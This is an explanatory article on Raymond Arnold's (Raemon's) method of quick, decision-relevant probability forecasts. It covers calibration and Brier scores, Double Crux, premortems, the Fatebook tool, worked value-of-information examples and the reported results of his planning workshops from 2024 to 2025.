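# Raemon's "fluent, cruxy predictions": quick forecasts about what would change one's plans

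## Forecasting, cruxes and the search for better feedback, up to early 2024

"Fluent, cruxy predictions" is a method for making quick probability forecasts while planning, about the questions whose answers would change the plan. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, published it in July 2024 in a post of the same name. He works on the discussion site LessWrong at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site. Most of the method's parts are older. The scoring comes from forecasting research, and much of the rest comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that has taught reasoning techniques in workshops.

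### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often things happen. Suppose someone makes ten predictions, such as "I will finish the draft by Friday" or "the landlord will reply this week", and gives each a 70% chance. About seven should come true. If only four do, the person was probably overconfident, and if all ten do, probably underconfident. But ten is a small sample. Even a perfectly calibrated person gets exactly seven only about 27% of the time, so judging someone's calibration takes a long record of resolved predictions (ones that the forecaster has marked as having come true or not).

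The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Each of the ten predictions was made at 70%. One that came true scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one that failed scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better. These two average 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to everything. Over all ten, with seven hits and three misses, the average is 0.21, which is better than 0.25. If the forecaster had said 90% each time, the same outcomes would have averaged 0.25, so overconfidence would have erased the advantage over always answering 50%.

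People can get better at forecasting with training. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015 and randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a short training module. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the module took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over untrained volunteers, across four years of tournaments. The gain is fairly solid, but the organisers wrote the questions, which were about geopolitics and had deadlines and rules for judging them, and the volunteers only had to supply probabilities. Someone planning a vague project has to work out what to forecast, a skill the experiment did not test. A Brier score also doesn't measure whether a question was worth asking, so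 forecasters can score well by predicting only near-certain events.

### Cruxes

CFAR's work has a more specific version of the idea of a question worth asking, based on the crux, which is something a person could learn that would change their mind. The term became common through Double Crux, a technique for two people who disagree, which CFAR explained with the example of school uniforms. One person believes that middle school students should wear them, and the other disagrees. The two look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that both their positions depend on, instead of trading arguments. That statement might be that uniforms soften class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other's clothes. The first person would stop supporting uniforms if she learned that they don't have this effect, and the second would start supporting them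 if he learned that they do.

The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Operationalize it, which means turning it into something the two could observe. "Should you be more outgoing?" becomes "Should you have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning?"
3. Each person lists their own cruxes, and the two compare lists for an overlap.
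4. Imagine the shared crux settled each way, and check whether one's mind really would change.
5. Repeat, since the first crux is often still too abstract to test and a more concrete one may lie beneath it.

Step 3 is where people get stuck. CFAR acknowledged this, writing of "some form of magic in the search for cruxes" that its instructors had not pinned down. Some people find their own cruxes easily. To others, a belief feels too basic to break down, or seems to rest on eight partial reasons of which any five would be enough. In the CFAR handbook version of *Double Crux*, Sabien mentions a separate class on searching one's own beliefs, which participants took first. The instructor Eli Tyre had mainly developed it, and nobody had written it up when Sabien published the chapter. One of CFAR's tips is for people who are stuck to stop asking "why do I believe this?" and make predictions instead.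 In the uniforms example, they would describe the better world that uniforms would supposedly bring about, and notice which parts of the description matter most to their belief.

A person can look for cruxes alone, and Raemon works with this solitary version. For example, a researcher might be deciding whether to spend three months building a software tool. Whether the team next door would use it is a crux only if a "no" would make her drop the project, however interesting the answer might be. In *Finding Cruxes*, a 2026 follow-up that names Double Crux as a forerunner, Raemon argues that decisions are better for practice than opinions about philosophy or politics, because people rarely encounter anything that would correct a wrong opinion about those subjects.

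### The inner simulator and Murphyjitsu

Once the researcher has her crux, she needs a probability, and she may have no data. CFAR suggested asking what it called the inner simulator, the intuitive sense of what will happen next when one pictures a concrete scene. The handbook chapter *Murphyjitsu* gives the example of a laptop balanced on the edge of a table in a busy office, which anyone can predict will fall without having to reason about it.

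The simulator learns from experience, so it does well on social situations and routine tasks. It needs specific details, such as the opening line of last week's argument, rather than a summary like "every little thing turns into a fight". It handles large numbers badly, so people will donate about the same to save 8,000 birds as 800,000. Worse, its answers feel just as certain outside its experience. Drivers who skid on ice for the first time often slam on the brakes, because braking has always stopped the car before. This is a concern when using the simulator on new kinds of research, where nobody has much relevant experience, and it is one reason to write the intuitive answers down as forecasts and check them later.

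Murphyjitsu is a planning technique that CFAR built on the simulator and named after Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. The planner lists the plan's concrete steps, then imagines a message from some months ahead reporting that it failed. If the news would be a shock, the plan passes. Otherwise, the planner asks what went wrong, takes one action to prevent it, and imagines the failure again, repeating this until failure would be a shock. The case for such an elaborate routine is that simply asking people to be pessimistic doesn't work very well. In a study that the chapter cites, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as it could. Their average estimate was 48.6 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5.

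According to the chapter, support for Murphyjitsu as a whole is anecdotal, but there is formal research on its main ingredient, known as the premortem. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the version for teams. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, everyone privately writes down reasons why, and the group reads them out one at a time until every reason has been heard. In one session, on software for military air-campaign planners, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

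### What the experiments on imagined failure found

Klein based the method on a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly occurred produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A longer list of worries has some value, but much less than better foresight. Klein added the word "correctly" when he credited the study with showing that imagining an event as having already happened improves people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

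Later experiments mostly measured confidence. The same review describes a 2010 study in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under one of five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed cut their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a plan for handling a university security breach. Here too, those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did a filler task. Klein co-authored the 2010 study and Veinott worked on both, so the studies are not fully independent of each other or of the method's inventor.

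The best evidence on quality is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which the review also covers. They randomly split 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real case, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original project had missed. A panel of senior faculty rated the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the serious risks the original project had missed.

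The evidence on whether premortems change what people do is discouraging. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three studies and a pilot with a total of 2,345 people, who made basketball and fantasy football predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and made them no more likely to act to improve their results. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams (68 people) through a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and nearly as many remedies. Excessive complexity was among their main worries, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

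Murphyjitsu might help with this because the planner has to look for internal causes as well as external ones, and every round requires an action. Nobody has tested whether these features help. A planner could also finish several rounds with a well-defended plan without ever asking whether a different plan would be better, which is the sort of question a crux is for.

### Fatebook

Checking intuitions against results requires a record, and few people kept one because it used to be tedious. Sage, a charity that builds forecasting tools, launched Fatebook in 2023 to try to fix this. The tool is free, and its *About* page says it aims to be the fastest way to make and track predictions.

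To make a prediction on Fatebook, the user types a question, enters a probability and presses return. If the question contains a date, Fatebook uses it as the resolution date and emails the user that day with a reminder to mark the question yes, no or ambiguous. Fatebook uses the resolved questions to calculate a Brier score and draw a calibration chart, and users can tag questions to keep separate track records for, say, work and politics. Predictions are private by default. In the Slack version, colleagues can add their own forecasts to a shared question, with an option to hide other people's forecasts so that the first one doesn't influence the rest.

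Fatebook's browser extension probably matters most for planning. Someone writing in an online document can open a prediction box with a keyboard shortcut and paste the finished forecast into the text without leaving the page. In a later review of Fatebook, Raemon called the extension crucial. He also complained that predictions took up too much room in Slack, where he usually wanted about three to approach one question from different angles.

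Even when predictions are quick to make, their purpose can be unclear. When Fatebook launched, one prospective user asked whether people did anything with such records beyond checking how often they were right. Another already had a use for them. They would assign a high probability to finishing a task that day, then finish it to protect their score. That may work fairly well against procrastination, but it makes the score a poor measure of foresight.

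### The feedback-loop proposal of August 2023

Raemon came to forecasting from a different problem, how to get better at thinking. He had spent twelve years around people with that goal and believed he had improved, though not "overwhelmingly obviously". In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, posted in August 2023, he claimed that hard things are hard because they have bad feedback loops (cycles of acting, seeing the result and adjusting), and that some of the most important work has the worst ones. His main example was AI alignment research, where respected researchers disagree about which parts of the problem are difficult and even about what counts as progress, and where the event they are preparing for has never happened. They therefore can't improve just by practising and checking their results. He proposed that trainees treat building better feedback loops as the main product of their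 training, ahead of any particular skill.

He began with *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little formal mathematics or physics:

1. Solve a puzzle, aiming to be 95% confident in the answer before looking it up.
2. Work out how one could have solved it better.
3. Grade oneself partly on the answer, but mainly on whether one learned something new about how to think.
4. Pick the next puzzle for how much it is likely to teach.

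Around this loop was a slower one for checking whether you were getting better at the puzzles, and a still slower one for checking whether you were getting better at your job. Getting better at your job is what matters, and doing the puzzles can't measure that. Raemon chose them because they were readily available, and he expected to find something better.

The puzzles are near one end of a spectrum, among exercises with clear answers but doubtful relevance. At the other end are real goals, such as designing software that helps intellectual progress, which are fully relevant but where success is hard to see. In Raemon's telling, CFAR and Leverage Research, another group that worked on training the mind, had started from the vague end and moved a step or two towards the concrete. He set out to go the other way, working up from puzzles to, perhaps, week-long research projects. Once he started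 running trial workshops, he found it more effective to work from both ends. After a few puzzles, he had participants ask how the exercise connected to their day jobs, which skills they wished they had there, and what exercise would train those skills. If they couldn't think of an exercise, they could at least build more reflection into their work.

All this was based on a couple of weeks of trials, and Raemon said it was too early to tell whether it worked. He sketched a proper test in which a large group would spend months on hard problems from several very different fields, tackling the fields in random order and recording as they went whether they expected their current approach to work. If people who reached a field late in the programme did better on it than those who reached it early, and better than a control group, the training would have transferred from one kind of problem to another.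 He called the plan expensive and a first draft.

One commenter on the theory objected that feedback loops suit engineering, where the goal is known, but could harm a young science that is still working out its goal. Another proposed judging loops by speed, noise and richness, meaning how much information each result carries. He pointed out that forecasting does poorly on speed and richness, because an answer may take months or years to arrive and then amounts to a few bits. He suggested writing down the reasoning along with the number, so that forecasters can use the outcome to correct their whole chain of thought.

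Raemon still included forecasting in the scheme. His description of *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, the series of posts that followed, gives the physics puzzles as its example of a concrete feedback loop. Its vaguer example is the skill of making cruxy predictions about the outcomes of one's own plans and becoming calibrated on them.

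## The method as set out between April and July 2024

Raemon had wanted calibration training for real life since 2020. He tried simple calibration games, but they felt contrived and he wasn't sure they would help with anything else. He kept practising on and off, but didn't feel good enough at it for it to matter until the spring of 2024. In the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* (2024), written just after he ran the workshop, he explained why it had taken so long. The things that are easiest to predict rarely help with a decision, and useful predictions take a lot of work to put into words. People won't do that several times a day, so they never get enough practice to become calibrated on the things they care about.

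### From observables to cruxes

In *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, Raemon described changing his own habits from "observables-first" to "cruxy-first". An observables-first forecaster looks for something easy to check that is related to the project. The researcher who is deciding whether to build a software tool might predict that she will finish a prototype by the end of the month, but she would probably keep building even if she were a week late. A cruxy-first forecaster starts with whatever would change the decision, even if it is still vague, and then looks for better data or a way to observe it. The researcher's crux is whether the team next door would use the tool. She could show them a rough mock-up on Monday and predict whether at least two people will ask by Friday when they can have it.

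Raemon's main claim is that being fluent at making these predictions is far better than merely being able to make them. Someone fluent can make a prediction without losing their train of thought, so forecasting becomes part of planning instead of a separate chore. He uses it both for six-month plans and for deciding what to do in the next hour. Daily use then makes a person calibrated in whatever areas they work in, so they know how far to trust their intuitions.

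The argument is plausible as far as daily use. Calibration is harder to achieve because it takes many resolved predictions, and the cruxiest questions often take a year or more to resolve, while some never do. If the researcher drops the tool, she won't find out whether the team would have used it, so her record will mostly cover the plans she chose. Raemon was unsure how far calibration transfers from one area to another. He recommended practising on the kinds of plans one makes, which at least reduces the need for transfer.

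### Where predictions enter a plan

Forecasting is one tool in a larger routine, which Raemon follows whenever he is about to spend a lot of time or money on something:

1. Ask what the goals are.
2. Come up with at least two ways of reaching them that he really believes in.
3. Look for cruxes that would favour one plan over the other.
4. Reduce the uncertainty about those cruxes.
5. Pick a plan and carry it out.

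Raemon uses predictions at steps 3 and 4. Trying to write one down at step 3 shows whether a supposed crux is concrete enough to check. At step 4, he often avoids a demanding experiment by asking himself what he actually expects to happen. He describes this as using slow, deliberate thinking to find important questions that he could answer well with fast intuition (CFAR's inner simulator). He then records the answers as forecasts.

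Step 2 matters because a forecast becomes useful when there is another plan to compare it with. Someone with only one idea can forecast that it will go "pretty well", decide that this is good enough, and carry on as before. Raemon suggests having one alternative that fits fairly easily into one's current life and another that is radically different. In the spring version of the routine, he asked for two to five plans at each of three levels: the overall strategy, the current goal and the immediate tactics. He also does a quick version for tasks of 30 to 60 minutes, and says that thinking of alternatives then takes him a couple of minutes.

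A graduate student who had taken a two-hour class with Raemon wrote up a more mechanical version in *Metastrategy get-started guide* (2024). The planner has a default plan and a backup they would happily switch to. They attach a crux to the default plan, in the form of a dated observation, and log its probability in Fatebook. On that date, they keep the default plan or switch to the backup, depending on what they observe. Smaller steps have their own cruxes, which come due before the crux of the larger plan. The student reasoned that people are very good at convincing themselves that whatever they are doing is best, so they should commit in advance to what would make them stop.

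The guide treats a crux mainly as an observation that would trigger a change of plan. In Raemon's post, a forecast can change the plan immediately, before there is anything to observe. The guide's approach probably protects better against rationalising, but it depends heavily on the choice of observation, since one noisy result could end a good plan. The student warned that they might have misunderstood parts of the method. Raemon welcomed the guide but called it only one part of a larger practice centred on spending time thinking about strategy at all.

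### How much an answer is worth

Decision analysts measure how cruxy a question is by its value of information, which *Value of Information: Four Examples* (Vaniver, 2011) defines as how much answering the question allows someone to improve a decision. If no answer would change the decision, the value is zero. After finding a tick, Vaniver looked into getting tested for Lyme disease and learned that the advice was not to test people who still had no symptoms after 30 days. Such tests produce false positives, so even a positive result might not have justified treatment.

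Suppose, in an example that isn't Raemon's, that plan A is worth 100 if people use the result and 0 if they don't, while plan B is worth 40 either way. If the chance that people will use the result is p, plan A is worth 100 × p on average, so it is the better choice when p is above 40%. A planner who puts the chance at 50% will choose A and expect 50. If she could learn in advance whether people will use the result, she would choose A if they will and B if they won't, which averages 70. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 20.

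Now suppose that plan B yields only 5. The planner is as unsure as before and would still switch to plan B after a "no", but she would gain very little by switching. Knowing the answer would raise her average from 50 to 52.5, so the answer is worth only 2.5.

| Chance that people use plan A's result | Value of knowing, if B pays 40 | Value of knowing, if B pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4.5 |
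| 40% | 24 | 3 |
| 50% | 20 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.5 |

So a question is cruxy when the planner is close to switching plans and the plans differ enough for a wrong choice to matter. Calibration matters when an error changes her choice. Suppose, in the same example, that she says 50% when the true frequency is 30%. If B yields 40, she keeps choosing A, which yields 30 on average, 10 less than B. If B yields 5, A is the right choice either way and her error makes no difference. These values are also upper limits on what she should spend to find out, since a survey or mock-up rarely gives a definite answer.

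Raemon doesn't do this kind of calculation in his post. He looks for cruxes by asking himself questions and noticing which answers matter to him. That may be reasonable, because the calculation needs a list of options with payoffs, and step 2 of his routine is a search for options. Vaniver makes a similar point about choosing a career, where finding the options is probably harder than picking among them.

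Looking for cruxes first has some outside support. A commenter on Vaniver's essay cites the consultant Douglas Hubbard, author of *How to Measure Anything*, who says that the variables businesses put most effort into measuring are usually the ones least worth measuring, a pattern he calls measurement inversion. For *Conditional Trees*, published a month after Raemon's post, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and asked which events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 questions from the answers. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how far each one would move their own estimate. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions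 on two forecasting platforms.

The result is encouraging but limited. Nobody had chosen the popular questions for what they might reveal about extinction, so the comparison strongly favoured the interview questions. The forecasters were also guessing how they would change their minds, which people may be bad at, and the researchers measured changes in belief, not decisions. The process took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues say its main drawback is the labour it required. Raemon wanted to do something similar alone, in a minute or two, and the study doesn't show whether such a short process would still help.

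### Questions for finding a crux

Raemon thinks that operationalizing cruxy questions is the most important part of the skill, though reducing friction with a tool such as Fatebook is the easiest part to start on. He admitted that much of what he knew about it was hard to convey. In the *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* he offered four prompts that he found helpful:

- What would I physically see if plan A failed?
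- What would I see if plan A mattered less than I had thought?
- What would I see if plan B were far better than plan A?
- What experiment would tell me most about the plan, even if it were absurdly expensive?

He also had two stock predictions for almost any plan. He estimated the chance that something he hadn't foreseen at all would change his strategy, and the chance that he would botch a sound plan through some basic error.

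Raemon wrote that most of the immediate value comes from wording the question, before he assigns a probability. A well-worded question is often enough for him to notice that he doesn't expect the plan to work. The probability becomes useful later, when he can compare it with what happened.

By July Raemon had arranged his questions into three sets, one of which is about costs and benefits. The planner asks what the biggest benefits of the favoured plan would be, what they would observe if those benefits arrived, how likely that is, and what the plan would cost. Then they ask about the benefits and costs of the main alternatives, a comparison that Murphyjitsu lacks.

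Another set is about long-term goals. Many plans are the first step toward a larger goal, and a plan can achieve its immediate aim without advancing that goal. Raemon asks what he would see in the world one to four years after finishing if the plan had helped with the larger goal, and if it hadn't. The researcher's tool, for example, might have many users and still make no difference to the research she built it for.

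Raemon uses the remaining set when his answer is "maybe". His sense of whether a project will succeed is often "kinda", or about 55%, or he can't picture the outcome clearly at all. He then asks what he would see a year later if the project had been a resounding success. This can feel like daydreaming at first, but he often realizes that the success is possible with a lot more work than he had planned, and thinks of specific steps to add. He adds them and forecasts again.

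This is close to Murphyjitsu, as Raemon acknowledges, but he also asks about the distant outcome he cares about, in addition to whether the plan will work, and he finishes with written predictions that train his sense of surprise. Imagining success could, however, raise a planner's forecast without improving the plan, and the planner would find out only by checking the forecast later.

### The feeling of a crux

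Even with good prompts, people can write down respectable predictions that have no bearing on what they will do. Raemon calls this "fake work". To avoid it, he looks for a sort of vertigo that comes when a question threatens something he was relying on.

Raemon gives the example of an argument in which he claimed that empathy, besides being nice, makes people more effective at their jobs. His colleague Oliver Habryka asked whether he really thought more empathy would make Elon Musk better at his job, and Raemon's heart sank. The question had turned his belief into something that could be false, and he didn't know which way he would bet.

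Nobody could settle that bet, because nobody can make Musk more empathetic and watch what happens. Raemon thinks it was useful anyway, because it replaced a general hope that empathy is good with a question about a specific person, which his intuition could assess. That seems right, but the example also shows a weakness of relying on the feeling. One vivid person is a poor test of a claim about people in general, and a question can be unsettling without being relevant to any decision. If Raemon had been deciding whether to run an empathy course for office managers, Musk's case should have counted for very little.

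### Vague questions, notes and games

When no convenient observation would show whether a decision was right, Raemon uses a subjective prediction with demanding wording, such as that a year from now he will think it was "pretty clearly correct" to have left his job. If he asked only whether leaving had been a good decision, the answer would probably be "maybe, kinda", which wouldn't resolve the prediction. The stricter wording leaves less room to argue, but it doesn't remove the bias of judging one's own choices, since someone who has left a job has reasons to be glad they did.

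He also makes several predictions on one topic when no single one captures what he is unsure about. For the job, he might ask whether in a year he will:

- clearly regret leaving
- clearly be glad he left
- have a steady paycheck
- have a certain amount saved
- feel clearly happier than he remembers being in the old job.

He might also ask whether he will feel relieved the day after quitting, and whether a particular trusted friend will think he spent the year on something at least as important as the job. His answers about regret and gladness are sometimes inconsistent, which shows that his intuition is less settled than either answer suggests. The questions about money and the friend's opinion provide a check from outside his own feelings.

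If a prediction occurs to Raemon while he is busy thinking, he types a marker such as "PREDICTION" and comes back to it afterwards. He most often uses "PROMISING", for an idea that feels compelling. He started using it while solving levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* and predicting whether his current approach was on the right track. Over time, he could learn from these notes how often that feeling is right.

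For faster practice, Raemon recommends turn-based video games that the player hasn't tried before, because they allow time to think and give results within minutes. He suggests that beginners predict as much as they can about how the game works. Once that is easy, they should ask which unknowns would affect their strategy and, before each choice, what they might learn that would make them wish they had chosen differently. A player leaning toward one of two moves might predict that a certain resource will be scarce in a few turns. The prediction is cruxy if that scarcity would make the other move better.

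### Forecasts about the post itself

While writing *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions*, Raemon stopped to ask whether he could make any cruxy predictions about it. He entered two in Fatebook and added another a while later:

- **65%:** within a week, one to three people will have commented that they got a Fatebook account because of the post.
- **50%:** within a week, one or two people will have used the browser extension to paste a prediction into a comment.
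- **10%:** within two years, someone else's post with at least 100 karma (LessWrong's voting score) will link to it approvingly.

He then described the thinking behind them. He most wanted readers to be making such predictions skilfully years later, but he wouldn't know who had read the post, so he would have nobody to ask. Thinking about this, he noticed that he didn't expect many readers to do anything, and began to wonder why he was putting in the effort.

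Raemon concluded that his main reason for writing was to add to a lasting body of ideas from which other people might develop new techniques, which is roughly what the 10% forecast is about. He also realised that readers were more likely to try the method if he asked them to and made it easy. So in the middle of the post he asked them to go to Fatebook right away and make a couple of predictions that would resolve within days or a week.

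Read literally, the 65% forecast would be wrong if four people got accounts, even though that would be a better result for Raemon. All three forecasts would resolve after he had published, too late to change what he wrote. The improvement came from asking what effects he expected, which fits his view that most of the immediate benefit lies in asking the question. The improvement also made the forecasts harder to interpret, because the appeal raised the chance that people would sign up.

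### Two sets of predictions about one workshop

His other worked example comes from the Fractal Strategy workshop. Ten days before it, he and a colleague set out to predict how it would go. An obvious candidate was that someone would later use a technique from the workshop, but this had no date and didn't specify what counted as using one.

The colleague's predictions were more concrete. One was that six months later a participant would have set a ten-minute timer to brainstorm strategies for a problem. Another was that within a year a participant would change their plans, or skip straight to the hard part of a project, in a way that seemed related to the workshop. Raemon asked whether his boss would think it made sense for him to continue, whether people would pay enough to support the workshops (ideally thousands of dollars each), and whether Open Philanthropy or another large donor would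 fund them. He also asked whether he would find a cofounder, and whether he would think the project valuable enough to run another workshop by the end of the year.

The colleague's questions seem closer to the purpose of a workshop, and Raemon agreed that a workshop couldn't be very useful if nobody used what it taught. But he expected a first attempt to have many problems. He also thought a workshop would need about six months of follow-up coaching to work properly, which he was deliberately not offering for this trial run. So he would not have taken it as a reason to give up if participants had stopped using the techniques. His immediate decision was whether to continue, and this depended on support. Without his boss's approval, he would have had to raise money and work independently.

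The colleague, considering the same workshop, thought funding would be fairly easy to get and worried much more that the training would have no effect on people. Someone with those beliefs would change their plans little on hearing that a donor was interested, but might change them a lot on hearing that participants had gone back to their old habits.

Raemon's predictions changed what he did. He decided that the most important question on the feedback form was how much participants would pay for the workshop, and for an ideal version tailored to them. He also planned a form to measure interest in future workshops. Because the workshop's main purpose was now to learn which parts needed work, he included some classes he was less confident about.

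Willingness to pay is evidence that people expect a workshop to help them, but they can be wrong. Raemon said another crux for him was whether the method would produce clear results after a year's work. That question was slower and harder to answer than the one about money, and a planner who always focuses on the cruxes of the next decision could keep putting it off.

### Raemon's disclaimer

Raemon described the method as full of promise, but said he had not yet done the work that would clearly demonstrate its value. He had kept track of earlier ideas that felt promising, and fewer than half had worked out. He was developing the method because he didn't know how to tell whether his projects were worthwhile. He could see what it would take to make this one work properly, but he wasn't sure it was worth the effort.

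Raemon knew that people in his field often get excited about a technique that sounds good and publish it without evidence. More careful people wait until they are confident, so readers mostly hear from the less careful ones. He published anyway, partly because he thought the community had been healthier when people shared their ideas enthusiastically, and partly so that others could follow and experiment with the work. He expected to understand the method better in a year, and asked readers to try it and report how it went.

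## The workshops and the dispute over whether the training works, 2024 to 2025

Raemon first taught the method in spring 2024, at a four-day workshop on making better plans. He had originally hoped to eventually offer a "cognitive boot camp" of up to three months. MATS, a programme that trains new AI alignment researchers, was coming to Lighthaven, the event centre where he works, and he wanted to try out exercises on its students first. A colleague objected that people mostly either have the habits of mind that alignment research needs or don't, and that even a great deal of teaching makes little difference. The colleague also expected that a three-month course, even if it could work, would take a year or two to develop.

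Raemon disagreed, but thought that if planning could be taught, he should be able to come up with a better plan himself. He spent an hour listing alternatives, such as weekly coaching for researchers and assistants to keep them focused. He ended up teaching several related skills in a few days.

### Four days of puzzles and plans

Participants sent in their plans for the next week or two and for the next one to six months. They spent the first day on exercises with quick answers. They worked on a puzzle made of dots and a grid without knowing its goal, and on a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. They were supposed to keep thinking until they were 95% confident, and then ask themselves how they could have got there faster.

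They also played *Luck Be a Landlord*, a game in which the player builds up a slot machine to pay the rent. They spent five minutes on each turn. For the first three turns they made as many Fatebook predictions as they could, and for the next three they tried to compare their options numerically. They also forecast how the other exercises would go.

On the second day, participants answered prompts about their big-picture plans and wrote up at least two that they found compelling. They spent the third morning on exercises of their own choosing. In the afternoon they worked on their second-favourite plan, so that it would start to feel like a real option. On the last day they planned the following week and predicted which of the workshop's practices they would still be trying a week, a month and a year later, then used Murphyjitsu to make those practices more likely to last. People mostly worked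 alone, while Raemon and Eli Tyre, whom he had hired to help, went round talking to them.

Raemon wanted people to make enough cruxy predictions in four days to reach "fluency escape velocity", the point where predicting feels easy enough that they would keep doing it at home.

### What the first participants thought

Nine people came and two dropped out along the way. Raemon got substantial feedback from the other seven and a few notes from the two who left. The *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* lists the individual answers, and their number varies by question:

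| Question | Answers | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most they would have paid for this workshop | 6 | about $800 | $300 to $1,500 |
| Most they would pay for an ideal version tailored to them | 7 | about $5,000 | $2,000 to $10,000 |
| How worthwhile it was, from 1 to 7, where 4 means about the same as what they would otherwise have done | 8 | 5.5 | 4 to 7 |

Two of the eight people who answered gave a rating of 4, meaning they thought they would have done about as well without the workshop. Nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Two people said they basically no longer had a concrete plan, because they had spent much of the time working on how they plan. A third had turned the original plan into one step of a new one, and a fourth realised they badly needed a vacation.

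Raemon wasn't sure that a major change was a realistic goal for one workshop, since it had taken him about three weeks of using the techniques to change his own plans significantly. He also thought that most people hadn't combined the skills into a single method. He had only thought of the "fractal strategy" framing the day before.

The figures are for the whole workshop, so they are little evidence about the predictions in particular, though Raemon's list of major changes for next time included finding better prompts for operationalizing predictions. He also wanted to find out which skills helped people and concentrate on those.

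### What a price can show

Raemon asked about money because Lightcone had bills to pay and because he thought such workshops only made sense if they radically changed people's plans or skills, in which case people should be willing to pay a lot. A price is also harder to inflate out of politeness than a rating.

But these prices were hypothetical, and participants gave them to the person who had just spent four days teaching them. Even if the three people who gave no price would have paid nothing, the average would drop only to $550, well above the $200 he charged. So the workshop was probably worth the fee to the group as a whole.

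The prices aren't evidence that anyone's plans improved. They also partly reflect how much money people have, since some participants said they would pay more if they had more. Raemon thought the people who benefited most from the workshop were at a stage of life where planning was clearly what held them back. One person who valued the workshop at about $300 would have paid $2,000 more for extra help and attention, which suggests some of the demand was for personal coaching.

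### The later workshops

By early 2025 Raemon had run the workshop six times, with an average of about four participants. Nine people came to the first, so the other five workshops averaged about three. He estimated he had put six or seven months of full-time work into the project over about two years.

When Raemon asked the first group again after six months, their average valuation had risen to about $1,100, although some said the workshop hadn't really been valuable in the end. The rise is encouraging because people had had time to get over the excitement of the event and try the skills at work. But the group was so small that one or two enthusiasts could account for it. Raemon was still collecting six-month answers from the second and third workshops, and the early ones suggested lower ratings. He might have hoped for higher ones, since Tyre had told him that workshops tend to start working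 well on the third attempt.

Raemon had never expected much from the format, because he thought people needed a couple of weeks to have a real chance of forming new habits. After the first workshop he was most excited about teaching teams of decision-makers from one organisation, who would share the background to a plan and have the resources to carry it out. Later he considered spreading the workshop over three Saturdays, so that people could try the skills during the week and bring back the problems they ran into. He worried that more of them would fail to turn up, and thought of offering a partial refund to anyone who attended every session.

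Raemon thought the format most likely to work was a residential programme of three or four weeks, in which people would work on an ambitious and confusing project of their own, with occasional lessons and check-ins. This would be much closer to his 2023 proposal. It would also differ enough from the short workshops that their results are weak evidence either way about whether it would work.

### An enthusiastic account from October 2024

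The most detailed outside account is *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* (2024), by a research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Raemon had cut the October workshop to two and a half days to fit it into a weekend. The research lead valued it at between $1,000 and $10,000, and thought it could be worth more than $100,000 to someone influential who tried really hard to adopt its tools. They guessed that within about three weeks the techniques had already saved them days of work, counting time they expected to save over the next few months.

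Their favourite exercise used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players usually learn the rules by pushing things around. Here they had to make a complete plan before touching anything, as if every experiment took weeks of engineering. After three levels the research lead noticed that they had made the same kind of mistake in each one: they had ruled out options too quickly because they were sure the world didn't work that way. They thought they probably did this in their research too.

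This is a plausible example of a game revealing a habit that matters elsewhere, but it doesn't provide much support for cruxy predictions. The research lead wanted more practice at noticing their own thoughts, writing them down while working, and brainstorming radically different approaches when stuck. They considered good calibration very powerful in general, but wrote that they weren't sure they were "super sold" on "3 plans, 2 frames, and a crux", the workshop's routine for comparing plans. They reported that Raemon himself thought generating plans in the first place was 40 to 60% of the skill of making better ones.

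The research lead was also an unusually receptive student, who had practised this sort of thing for years and found it strange that Raemon had to prove its worth. The time saved was only an estimate, since there was no way to know how those weeks would otherwise have gone.

### Whether puzzle skills transfer to real plans

A commenter on the research lead's account was less convinced. They argued that deliberate practice works best when it closely resembles the real task, and that planning a move in *Baba Is You* doesn't obviously resemble planning a research project. They would be persuaded if participants used the tools to make progress on big problems they had been stuck on before the workshop.

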